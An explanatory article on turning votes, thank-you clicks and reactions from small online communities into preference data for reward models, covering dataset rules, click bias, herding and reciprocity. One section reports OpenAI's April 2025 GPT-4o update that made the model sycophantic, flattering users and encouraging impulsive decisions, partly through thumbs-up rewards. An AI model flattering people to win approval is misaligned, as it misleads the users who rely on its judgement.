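# Small online communities as sources of preference data for AI

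## How community reactions become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of text. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. For the best-known AI systems, professional raters supply most of the judgements. Some training data comes instead from online communities, whose members have for years judged each other's writing without pay by pressing upvote or thank-you buttons.

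Here, a reaction signal is any one-click response to a post, such as a thank-you, upvote, downvote, or emoji. These signals are plentiful and easy to collect, and members usually give them without thinking about AI training. One voter's quirks hardly matter on a site with millions of voters, but they might in a community of a hundred people who know each other and mostly agree. A vote there can reflect friendship, loyalty, or the habits of a dozen regulars as well as the voter's opinion of the post. How much these influences affect a trained model depends on how the votes are turned into training data and used in training.

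### Preference pairs, reward models and policy models

The basic unit of the data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that somebody preferred. The label is purely comparative, so both responses may be wrong. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" response is often not a correct answer in any global sense.

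A reward model is trained on such pairs to give any response a score. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model's scores then guide the training of the policy model, the language model that people will eventually talk to.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, describes two ways to steer a policy model with a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the simpler method, the policy model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the policy model writes a group of responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. A penalty limits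 how far the policy model moves from its starting version. Either method shifts the policy model's output towards whatever the reward model learned from its training pairs, good or bad.

The scores themselves come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. The derivation, which Lambert gives in full, assumes that every response has a hidden positive strength p and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing the numerator and denominator by e^r(A) gives the formula above.

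If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. For each pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the preference people expressed. If they preferred A, the penalty is 0.31. If they preferred B, it is 1.31, and the next training step pulls the two scores closer. Over many pairs, the gap settles where the predicted odds match the observed ones. For example, when one kind of reply beats another in 80% of pairs, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

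The formula has no term for the reason behind a label. The gap is 1.39 whether careful replies win 80% of the time because they are careful, or popular members' replies win 80% of the time because their friends vote for them. In the second case, if popular members write in a recognisable way, the reward model will give higher scores to text written that way.

Adding more raters does not automatically fix this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons yield a single score, which is not a neutral measure of "human preference" because it also depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons, how the labels arose and which loss function was used. The survey makes the same argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy model on pairs without a separate reward model.

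### From votes to pairs

A forum thread already has nearly the same structure as preference data. The question serves as the prompt, the replies as the responses, and the vote counts rank the replies. But vote counts depend on a lot besides the reply itself.

The best-known problem with using votes and replies as labels is timing. For *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft Research trained a model to rank chatbot replies. They used 133 million pairs built from Reddit, about 41 million of them labelled by votes and the rest mostly by reply counts or by whether a reply was genuine. Early comments in a thread drew more votes and replies than late ones, so the team paired two comments only if they answered the same context, appeared within an hour of each other, and the winner led by more than a set threshold.

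A year later, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described what was probably the first large use of forum votes for alignment, meaning the effort to make a general assistant behave as people want. Later projects still build on it. The team prepared 5.8 million training pairs from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million from Reddit. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia and involved no votes; the team took edits that reverted suspected vandalism and labelled the restored text as better. In each Reddit pair, the comment with more upvotes was treated as the better one. Each StackExchange answer got a score equal to the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to the nearest whole number, with an extra point if the person who asked had accepted it. The rounding removes small leads, so answers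 with 12 and 20 upvotes both score 4 and cannot form a pair.

The team at Anthropic trained models first on the forum pairs and then on much smaller sets of purpose-made comparisons. They found that training on the forum pairs first reduced the number of purpose-made comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) draws on methods from a 2022 paper and handles timing more neatly. It holds 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A comment counts as preferred only if it was posted after the other comment and still scored higher. The later comment had less time to collect votes, so its higher score is evidence that readers preferred it. An earlier comment with a higher score may just have had more readers, so the dataset excludes such pairs.

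In SHP, the winning comment in each pair must be the later one. The documentation's explanation and timestamp field both support this, but one line states the rule backwards, which could easily mislead anyone rebuilding the dataset. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) also states that the later comment must win. It reused the rule to collect over a million pairs from 187 subreddits, and also required the winner to have at least twice the loser's upvotes.

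Wang and colleagues prioritized volume, collecting about 15 million pairs of StackExchange replies. Each pair contains two replies to the same question with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), counting the asker's acceptance as one more upvote. They describe no rule on timing. A reply needs a lead of only one vote to be preferred, and they defend this choice with a test in which pairs with narrow and wide margins produced about equally good models. In one pair, the question is where a beginner in front-end web development can find freelance work, and the preferred answer has 11 upvotes against 8 for the other.

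Researchers still use votes as labels. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses answer votes from Stack Overflow and Mathematics Stack Exchange, with the caveat that voters see answers sorted by votes, so the top answers get more exposure.

### A forum of 120 people

All of these datasets come from large public platforms. To see what the same recipes would do in a small community, take an invented forum with 120 active members, 12 of whom cast 70% of the votes. On average, each of the 12 casts nearly 6% of all votes, and each of the other 108 casts about 0.3%. One regular weighs as much as 21 ordinary members. (The effective number of raters, the number of equally active people who would produce the same concentration, puts this kind of lopsidedness into a single figure.)

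A member asks a question one morning and gets three replies. Reply A, posted at 9:00, gets 9 upvotes. Reply B, posted at noon, gets 14. Reply C, posted at 18:00, gets 6. Nobody downvotes any of the replies, and the asker doesn't accept one.

| Rule for forming a pair | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in net votes | B preferred | A preferred | B preferred |
| Later reply has the higher score | B preferred | no pair | no pair |
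| Different scores after taking logarithms and rounding | B preferred | no pair | B preferred |
| Posted within an hour of each other | no pair | no pair | no pair |

So one thread yields three possible pairs under the rule of Wang and colleagues, two under the StackExchange formula of Askell and colleagues, one under SHP's timing rule, and none under the one-hour window of Gao and colleagues. The doubled-votes requirement in Kumar and colleagues would also remove the pair of A and B, since 14 is less than twice 9.

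Whenever A and B form a pair, B wins by five votes. Five of the twelve regulars could account for that lead. The finished pair contains the question, the two replies and the label, but no record of who voted. The timing rules deal sensibly with exposure, but they don't stop a handful of people from outvoting everyone else.

Small communities also produce few usable comparisons. Most StackExchange questions have only one reply, and many replies have no upvotes, so Wang and colleagues had to discard a significant share of what they collected, though StackExchange is large enough that plenty remained. A forum of 120 people produces few threads with two replies and a clear difference in votes, so each usable pair has more influence. The forum would also have been too small for SHP, which required subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers and posts with a score of at least 10. Reddit's scores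 start at 1, so a score of 10 takes nine net upvotes, which is easy to reach on a big subreddit but amounts to 7.5% of the invented forum's active members.

### Voting on each other and rating a machine

Members can rate AI outputs directly, as well as vote on each other's posts. The best-known public example is Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 155,577 preferences from Arena's users, again using the Bradley-Terry formula. A small community could do much the same by adding an assistant to its chat server and letting members react to its messages.

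Output rating removes some of the distortions in forum voting but keeps others. Forum voters often know who wrote a post, and the author can upvote one of their posts the next week in return. A chatbot can't vote, so members can't trade votes with it. They might still reward it for sounding like one of them, and the twelve regulars can dominate the thumbs-up ratings as easily as they dominate the forum. Evidence about mutual upvoting is therefore of little use for assessing output rating, but evidence about lopsided participation or shared opinions is relevant to both output rating and forum voting.

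Peer voting and output rating also compare different kinds of text. Peer voting produces pairs of human-written posts, but the reward model must score machine-written responses, which read differently. Developers generally prefer comparisons between outputs of the model they are training, or a closely related one, which output rating can provide but peer voting cannot. Each model has its own writing patterns, and Lambert reports that reward data works better when it matches them.

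A thumbs-up on a single AI response has the drawback of not comparing it with another response. Almost everyone trains on comparisons between two responses, reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", according to Lambert in *Lecture 8*. Some methods can learn from single up-or-down labels, but developers use them less. A community that wants its ratings to fit the usual pipeline has to compare two responses to the same prompt.

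### Few people, dense ties, similar outlook

The phrase "small tight-knit community" conflates three properties that can occur separately: few members, dense ties (members know each other and interact repeatedly), and similar outlooks (members would tend to give the same verdict on the same post even if they had never met).

A community can easily be small, close-knit or like-minded without being the other two. The help board for an obscure piece of accounting software may have forty users who each come with one question and have only the software in common. A network of several thousand gamers may consist of groups that play together every evening but agree on little else. A political subreddit can have a huge membership of strangers who vote alike. Kumar and colleagues write that the same two comments under the same post would receive very different upvotes in r/askliberal and r/Conservative.

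Each property can distort the labels in a different way, so each needs a different remedy. When there are few people, chance and a few heavy voters can decide a label, and recruiting more voters helps. When members know each other well, they can vote for the author instead of the post, which hiding the author's name might reduce. Neither remedy corrects the slant that comes from a similar outlook. If the forum doubled to 240 members by inviting people who think like the first 120, its votes would look more reliable, with wider margins and fewer ties, but would have the same slant.

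The figures for the invented forum cover how many members it has and how unevenly they vote, but not how well they know each other or how much they agree.

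## What a thank-you, an upvote and a reaction each measure

In the invented forum, reply B beat reply A by 14 upvotes to 9. Turning that result into a label requires the large assumption that every upvote is a vote for the same thing. One member may have upvoted B because it solved her problem, another because he agreed with it, and a third because she wanted it to appear above bad advice further down the thread.

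### Four meanings of a click

A click can express gratitude to an author who helped the person clicking, or tried to. It can express agreement with what the post claims. It can be a judgement of quality, by a standard the voter would also apply to posts they disagree with. Or it can express a wish that other people see the post.

Upvotes work as training labels because a clear, correct answer to a common question earns all four. They work less well for posts like the ones below. The entries apply to a voter who knows the facts.

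| Post | Gratitude | Agreement | Quality | Wish that others see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong explanation of why someone's bread is dense, with a tip that happens to fix the bread | yes | no | mixed | only with a correction |
| A curt, correct correction of a popular member's post | rarely | yes | high | yes |
| A list of 40 mostly useless links that took someone a whole Saturday | yes | nothing to agree with | low | no |
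| A well-argued case for a view that the voter rejects | rarely | no | high | depends on the voter |
| A notice that the server will be down on Sunday | a little | nothing to agree with | hardly applies | yes |

A developer training an assistant mostly wants the quality column. Readers' gratitude adds votes to the bread reply and the list of links, while the correction loses votes because nobody enjoyed it. A few such pairs would do little harm, but if warm replies regularly get more votes than accurate ones, the reward model will learn to score replies on warmth.

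The choice of button narrows the meaning somewhat. A thank-you button specifically expresses gratitude, whereas an upvote could mean anything in the table. The meaning of an emoji depends on local custom. On one chat server, a skull means that a joke was very funny, and a pair of eyes means that someone plans to read the post later. A developer who counts every emoji as one point discards those distinctions. Adding a StackExchange asker's acceptance to the vote total also discards a distinction, since acceptance mainly shows that the answer worked for one person.

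### Who presses a thanks button, and why

Wikipedia has a feature just for thanks, which lets an editor click a link beside a particular change to thank whoever made it. In *Thanks for Stopping By*, Goel, Anderson and Zia (2019) counted who used it in a set of larger language editions, excluding English because of data restrictions. Generally, 4–6% of editors had ever given or received thanks, compared with 15–17% of those with at least five edits. Just under 5% of editors gave 80% of the thanks.

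In most of the languages, thanks went from newer editors to more experienced ones. In *Wiki Thanks*, Nemoto and Okada (2015) had already seen this pattern in seven editions, including English. More active editors also receive more thanks. On Italian Wikipedia, the most active fifth of thanked editors received about 120 thanks a year and the least active fifth fewer than three, counting only years in which they received any. Busy editors make more edits that others could thank them for, so a large total is weak evidence of the quality of any one edit.

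Wikipedia's public log shows who thanked whom and when, but not which edit the thanks was for. Without that information, an outsider could not build preference pairs from the log, though they could map which editors thank each other.

It is harder to tell from logs what people mean by thanks. Spiro, Matias and Monroy-Hernández (2016), in *Networks of Gratitude*, studied a system at a large multinational company where employees could send each other two thank-you messages a week. They had about 422,000 messages from four years and a survey of users. They started from an old idea in social theory that thanks acknowledges a debt outside any formal contract. Of the senders who answered, 76% wanted to show that they valued the recipient as a person, 38% wanted to give feedback, and nearly a third were repaying an obligation or promising to return the favour.

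Only 29 senders answered, so those percentages are rough, but the most common aim had more to do with the recipient than with the work. Senders' main reason for using the system instead of thanking someone in person was that the recipient's manager would hear about it. A thank-you can therefore partly express the sender's wish for someone else to see it.

Neither setting is a small community. The company had nearly 120,000 employees, and about 90% of the messages went to people outside the sender's team. In a group of 120 people who talk every day, a thank-you is probably more about the person and less about the post, though these studies can't show by how much. Members who thank each other also have a reason to exchange favours.

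### What a missing click means

In July 2014, German Wikipedia had about 14 thanks for every 1,000 edits, the highest rate among the seven editions that Nemoto and Okada compared. Korean Wikipedia had fewer than two. A developer who treats a missing click as a negative label is assuming that about 986 of every 1,000 German edits were bad, which is implausible.

Missing feedback also biases the record. People tend to click when they feel strongly, so posts that delighted or annoyed someone are over-represented and mildly useful ones are under-represented. Two related papers from 2026 try to correct for this bias when training reward models.

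In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues work with clicks, copies and upvotes. Their correction reweights the training examples by propensity score, the probability that a user gives feedback on a particular response. The standard way to do this is to divide each click by its propensity score.

Suppose 100 people read a joke and another 100 read a careful explanation. Sixty like the joke and 40 dislike it, and half of each group clicks, which gives 30 thumbs up and 20 down. Eighty like the explanation and 20 dislike it, but only 10% of those who like it click, compared with 40% of those who dislike it, which gives 8 thumbs up and 8 down. Judged by clicks, the joke is better liked, at 60% against 50%. Dividing each of the explanation's counts by the click rate for that group gives 80 likes and 20 dislikes, which recovers the true figure of 80%.

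The arithmetic is easy once the probabilities, 0.1 and 0.4, are known, but the developer has to estimate them because a log of clicks doesn't contain the opinions of people who stayed silent. Rare clicks then get very large weights. If members click on a certain kind of post 2% of the time, each click on it counts as 50. In a forum of 120 people, one person's mood would count for nearly half the membership.

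CausalRM also corrects for mistaken clicks. If 10% of clicks in each direction are mistakes, a response that 80% of people like will appear to please 74%, and anyone who knows the error rate can calculate the true 80%. The method includes a model of such errors in the quantity that training minimises. The team reports that policy models trained with the corrected reward models gained 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks.

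It is less clear that this would help with thanks given for effort. The member who thanked the compiler of 40 useless links made no mistake, because they were grateful. To correct for such thanks, a developer would need to know how often gratitude doesn't match quality, and for which authors, since popular members may get more of the generous clicks.

The companion method, ImplicitRM, deals with feedback that comes only in positive form. A forum with a thank-you button and no downvote is in that position. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a click as a product:

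Y = Y* × T

Here Y* is 1 if the user liked the response and 0 if not, T is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. A user clicks only if Y* and T are both 1. A missing click could come from a user who liked the response but isn't disposed to give feedback, one who didn't like it but would have clicked on a better one, or one who didn't like it and never clicks.

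The method estimates how likely each of these is. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of liking a reply and a 30% chance of being in the mood to click. The probability of a click is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the probability of silence is 0.76. The probability that the reader likes the reply but doesn't click is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. So if the reader doesn't click, there is still a 74% chance (0.56 / 0.76) that they liked the reply, and treating their silence as dislike would be wrong about three times in four.

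To test the method, the team took three datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which of the liked responses would get a click. They then measured how much of the variation in the original ratings each reward model could explain. On the UltraFeedback dataset, a model that treated silence as dislike explained 15%, and ImplicitRM explained 52%. On HelpSteer the figures were 12% and 31%, so even ImplicitRM left most of the variation unexplained. Its advantage was greatest when few satisfied users clicked, as is normal for a thank-you button.

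A reply that 80% of readers like and 30% would click on gets as many clicks as one that 30% like and 80% would click on. Click totals can't separate these cases, so the method depends on how well its estimates of liking and clicking generalise across different responses. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that these estimates are correct. It also assumes that every click reflects a real preference for the response, which is a strong assumption in a community where members thank people for trying. The paper leaves noisy clicks to future work.

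### How early votes affect later ones

Voters can usually see the current score before they add to it. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomised experiment, run on a news site similar to Reddit, that tested whether this changes their votes. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or no intervention. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups can be attributed to the artificial vote rather than to the quality of the comments.

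The first person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one. The advantage accumulated, and final ratings were 25% higher on average. Downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further downvotes, but other users corrected them with upvotes, MIT News reported. The upward effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

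The artificial votes could have raised scores by drawing in people who upvote everything. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, reports that the team checked for this and found little sign of it. The artificial votes did increase turnout, but they also changed how often the same kinds of people voted up rather than down. At least some voters seem to have changed their opinion of the comment, or the opinion they were willing to register.

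The site didn't sort comments by popularity. A post called *Meta* on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI, concluded that the bias would be worse on forums that do sort this way, since a high score there also brings more readers. The evidence from Reddit is mixed. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments and checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but had no reliable effect on comments. A downvote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and comments by 37%, with no sign of the correction that the earlier experiment had found.

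In both experiments, one early vote could change the outcome, but the kind of vote that did so differed. The comment results matter most for preference data because datasets such as SHP compare comments with each other.

Suppose two equally good replies would each have ended with 8 upvotes, but an early upvote raises one total by 25%, to 10. If any difference in net votes makes a pair, the reply with 10 upvotes is labeled as preferred. The logarithmic formula of Askell and colleagues gives both replies a score of 3, so they form no pair. Kumar and colleagues also exclude them, because they require one reply to have twice as many upvotes as the other. A coarse rule therefore removes some of the herding but leaves fewer pairs.

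If luck decides which replies get the early votes, herding mostly adds noise. Replies that would have won 80% of the time might win 74%, and the reward model would learn a score gap of 1.05 instead of 1.39. Herding does more harm if the same few people always vote first, because it then amplifies their tastes.

The strength of the effect in a small community is unknown. It could be stronger, because one vote out of 14 is a larger share than one out of 2,000 and the members know who is voting. It could also be weaker, because people who read every post and know every author may not need a score to form an opinion. Reddit is a poor guide here, because when Glenski and Weninger looked for friendships, they found that more than 99.9% of comments answered somebody the commenter had never replied to before. On the site in the earlier experiment, herding depended on whether people were looking at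 the opinions of friends or enemies.

Communities also differ in their voting habits. *Beyond Exchangeability* (2016) fitted a model of how much earlier votes and the order of replies influence voters, and found that a community's character explained its voting better than its technical subject matter did. This is a good reason not to apply the 25% figure to another forum. More encouragingly, once those influences were removed, the model's estimate of a reply's quality matched the tone of the comments on that reply more closely than the reply's displayed rank did.

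The closest thing to direct evidence from a smaller forum is inconclusive. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern informally tested whether a positive or negative first comment on a LessWrong article shifted the article's score. The estimated effect was medium to large, but the data didn't fit the statistical model, and Gwern doubts that there was an effect.

Voters in Wikipedia's administrator elections have to sign their names and can give a reason, but some simply defer to others. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) analysed 198,275 of these votes on 3,497 candidates. Nearly all included text, typically about a dozen words, and some of it amounted to "per nom", meaning that the voter agrees with whoever nominated the candidate. The study scored how far each vote diverged from its text, and in the tenth of votes with the highest scores, this sort of deference was about one and a half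 standard deviations above average. A "per nom" doesn't show whether the voter studied the candidate for an hour and had nothing to add or only glanced at the names above, and an upvote with no text shows even less.

A forum can check its votes by asking people who haven't seen them to judge the same posts. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) did this for Reddit by having players of an online game choose between paired images, then comparing their choices with the Reddit scores. It also measured how much the players agreed with each other, because no score can predict a choice on which people are evenly split. The invented forum could run a simple version by taking thirty pairs of old replies, hiding the names and scores, and asking people which reply in each pair is better.

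### Separate votes for approval and agreement

In 2022 LessWrong gave its members two votes on every new comment. One is for approval, which most members take to mean whether they want to see more or less of that kind of comment. The other is for agreement or disagreement with what the comment says. Only the approval vote affects the comment's visibility and the author's standing. Members can now approve of a strong argument while disagreeing with its conclusion, which a single vote could not record.

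The two buttons still cover four meanings. The approval vote combines gratitude, judgments of quality and the wish that others see a comment, so the list of 40 useless links would do as well as before. The agreement vote is also ambiguous, because a comment may contain five claims, of which the voter accepts four. Some members objected that the new system required two decisions about every comment, and voters can easily avoid the second by pressing both buttons the same way.

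There is little data on how often the two votes diverge. The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, adopted the same system, and a member plotted the two scores against each other in its first year. The scores were strongly related, with some exceptions, but the plot didn't include a correlation coefficient. People may overrate comments they agree with, or true comments may deserve both kinds of vote. The scores could also be related because comments with more readers get more votes of every kind, which a plot of raw totals can't rule out. Dividing each score by the number of voters would help, but both sites weight votes by the voter's standing, which makes the averages harder to interpret too.

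Comments that members approved of but disagreed with may be the most valuable part of the data for training. Without them, a reward model has no way to learn the difference between good reasoning and a conclusion members agree with. A small forum would produce few of them, so a developer might want to collect them on purpose.

### Thumbs up from a mass audience

Confusion between liking a reply and judging it good also occurs in large groups. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

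In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI had released the update after good results in automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

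The update combined several changes, so we can't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, and OpenAI said only that this data had probably amplified the problem. Even so, the case suggests that more voters may not fix a reaction signal. ChatGPT's users were mostly strangers to each other, and many of them may have pressed thumbs up just because a reply pleased them.

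## Reciprocity between members

Members of a small forum encounter the same authors every day and can upvote their posts in return for past votes. This gives members a reason to upvote a post regardless of its content. ChatGPT's users don't have this reason, because they are rating a machine's responses and most of them will never meet each other.

### Returned favours and shared tastes

In direct reciprocity, a member rates someone's posts favourably because that person has done, or may do, the same for them. Retaliation is the hostile version, in which a member answers a downvote with a downvote. In generalised reciprocity, someone who has received help goes on to help a third person.

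Homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, can look the same as direct reciprocity in a log of votes. Two members who both love long, heavily sourced answers may upvote each other for years without meaning to trade favours. If one of them stopped voting, the other would continue under homophily but stop under reciprocity. Votes that come from homophily at least express a real preference about text, although perhaps a narrow one.

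Some people admit to upvoting posts because of who wrote them. One user of the question-and-answer site Quora, interviewed for *Who is Authoritative?* (2012), said, "I'm much more likely to vote up someone I know," because that person would get a notification and be reminded of the voter. Most participants outside Silicon Valley rarely knew the authors they upvoted and didn't care who they were. In a forum of 120 people, members all vote on posts by people they know.

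Generalised reciprocity is less of a problem for preference data, since it doesn't direct votes to a particular author. *Help Converts Newcomers, Not Veterans* (Strahringer, Prüß and Riemer, 2026) found that receiving help on Stack Overflow made newcomers, but not veterans, more likely to help others. This may not be repayment, however. In an experiment on the same site, *Good Question!* (2026) found that one anonymous upvote on a question made its author 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's question within four weeks. The effect lasted at least twelve weeks, which fits a new habit or self-image better than a passing urge to give something back.

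Users seem to pass on negative ratings more readily than positive ones. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) compared people's voting in the weeks before and after others rated them. Those who received negative ratings voted more negatively on other users afterwards, while positive ratings had no significant effect. On Yahoo! Answers, Wu and Korfiatis (2013) found that the community as a whole was more likely to reciprocate when askers put in more effort relative to the benefit they took. Votes that reward a member's past contributions may be a poor measure of their latest post.

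### Measuring excess reciprocity

*Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks* (Livan, Caccioli and Aste, 2018) is the most careful attempt to separate returned favours from shared tastes. It uses three signed networks, in which each link is one user's positive or negative rating of another. On Slashdot, a technology news site, users label each other friend or foe. On Epinions, a product review site, they declare trust or distrust. The Wikipedia network covers 563 articles about politics, and its ratings are inferred from edits and reverts, which are classed as friendly or hostile. The analysis includes only users who gave or received at least ten ratings, which left 5,538 people and about 190,000 ratings on Wikipedia.

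Their measure of positive reciprocity is a simple fraction:

ρ⁺ = Γ⁺ / L⁺

L⁺ is the number of positive ratings, and Γ⁺ is the number of those whose recipient also rated the giver positively. If Ana and Ben rate each other positively and Ana also rates Carl positively, but Carl doesn't rate her, two of the three ratings are reciprocated, so ρ⁺ = Γ⁺/L⁺ is 67%.

A high fraction could arise by chance, especially among people who give and receive many ratings, so the team shuffled the networks and counted again. In the first null model, a baseline with the suspected effect removed, the computer repeatedly picks two positive ratings and swaps their targets. If Ana endorsed Ben and Carl endorsed Dora, Ana now endorses Dora and Carl endorses Ben. After many swaps, everyone has still given and received the same number of ratings of each kind, so reputations are unchanged, but any exchange of favours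 is gone.

The second null model also holds preference similarity fixed, as a stand-in for homophily:

S(i, j) = Σ A(i, k) × A(j, k), summed over every other user k

A(i, k) is 1 if user i endorsed k, −1 if i rejected k, and 0 if i never rated k. Two users who agree about three people and disagree about one have a similarity of 3 − 1 = 2. To preserve this similarity, the computer moves the ratings of like-minded users to the same new person, so two users who both endorsed Ben now both endorse Dora.

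On Wikipedia, recipients returned 17.6% of positive ratings. Shuffling reduced this to about 3.1% in the first model and 3.5% in the second, so the real rate was about five times the stricter baseline. The other two sites had even higher rates.

| | Slashdot | Epinions | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings with a match | 41.3% | 42.4% | 17.6% |
| Same figure in the first null model | 2.3–2.5% | 2.3–2.5% | 3.0–3.3% |
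| Reputation added per reciprocated positive rating | 0.0355 | 0.0220 | 0.0325 |
| Reputation added per unreciprocated positive rating | 0.0323 | 0.0156 | 0.0270 |

On Wikipedia, 8.5% of negative ratings had a match. The first model produced only about 2%, but the second produced about 9%, so shared likes and dislikes were enough to explain the hostile pairs without retaliation. Negative reciprocity exceeded both baselines only on Slashdot, where people openly call each other foes.

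In the last two rows of the table, reputation is the number of positive ratings a person received minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total received. One positive rating therefore counts for a tenth of the reputation of someone with ten ratings and a hundredth for someone with a hundred. Reciprocated ratings added more to reputation on average because they went disproportionately to people who had few ratings. The difference was about 20% on Wikipedia. In the shuffled networks, reciprocated ratings usually added less.

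Livan and colleagues then deleted reciprocated ratings to see how many it would take to close the difference. When they chose pairs of users at random and deleted any mutual endorsements, removing 3% of reciprocated positive ratings was enough on Slashdot, about 8% on Epinions and about 11% on Wikipedia. This method mostly affects less active users, because there are so many of them. Choosing ratings at random, which mostly affects the busiest users, took far more deletions. The least active users therefore accounted for most of the excess, though "least active" here still means someone with ten ratings. This makes sense because a newcomer gains much more from a traded endorsement than a veteran does.

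### How far the result carries over

The second null model doesn't fully control for homophily, the tendency of like-minded editors to endorse each other. Wikipedia editors who endorsed each other had an average similarity of 20.2, against 7.2 where only one had endorsed the other. When the team shuffled the network but kept reciprocity at its real level, mutual pairs had an average similarity of only about 11. The shuffling had removed some of the homophily, so part of the difference between 3.5% and 17.6% may still be due to shared taste.

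The team acknowledges that it also cannot separate collusion from honest mutual regard. Two good editors who notice each other's work would produce the same pair of links as two editors who collude. Reciprocity can even improve what people are rating. *You get what you give*, a study of Airbnb, models hosts and guests who put in more effort when the other side does, and finds that more reciprocal hosts get higher ratings. Similarly, if a forum member writes an especially careful answer for someone who once helped her, she deserves the upvote she gets for it.

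A more basic difficulty is that the ratings in the three networks, whether given or inferred, are of people, whereas a preference pair records a judgment between two answers. A member could be loyal to a friend in general and still vote honestly on the friend's answers.

Small communities add a problem of arithmetic. In the three networks, fewer than 1% of possible links existed, so two people would seldom have rated each other by accident. The invented forum has 120 × 119 = 14,280 possible links. If over a year members have given at least one upvote along half of them, about half of all links will have a match by pure chance. Livan and colleagues mention a correction for this:

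corrected ρ⁺ = (ρ⁺ − ξ) / (1 − ξ)

Here ξ is the share of possible links that exist. A forum with 60% reciprocity and a ξ of 50% has a corrected reciprocity of 20%. Without the correction, the forum would look more corrupt than Slashdot just because its members all know each other.

### What happens when people can't respond

Changes to a site's rules give better evidence about members' motives than a map of who rated whom. If members rate each other highly because they share tastes, their ratings shouldn't depend much on whether the recipient can see and respond to them.

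Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other after a sale, and the site published each rating immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) studied about 700,000 transactions. Each side left a rating about 70% of the time. Both did in 64% of sales, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently. Sellers rated 87% of buyers who had already rated them and 51% of those who hadn't. When both sides left bad ratings, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time, often within a day of the buyer.

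Only about 1% of mutual ratings on eBay were negative on both sides, but the threat of retaliation affected many more. Buyers who feared it could leave no rating or wait for the seller to rate first. In 2007 eBay added a second set of ratings that only buyers could give, and it showed sellers only the averages. Among buyers who gave the lowest score there, about 15% still left the seller a positive public rating. They had good reason to, because sellers responded to a negative public rating with a negative one 46.8% of the time, but did so only 0.4% of the time when the buyer gave a low score alongside a positive public rating.

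RentACoder, a marketplace for freelance programmers, began hiding the ratings that a client and programmer gave each other until both had rated or two weeks had passed. Bolton and colleagues report that the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 before the change to 0.21 after it. (A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Other changes on the site could also have contributed to the drop, although it came abruptly in the month of the switch.

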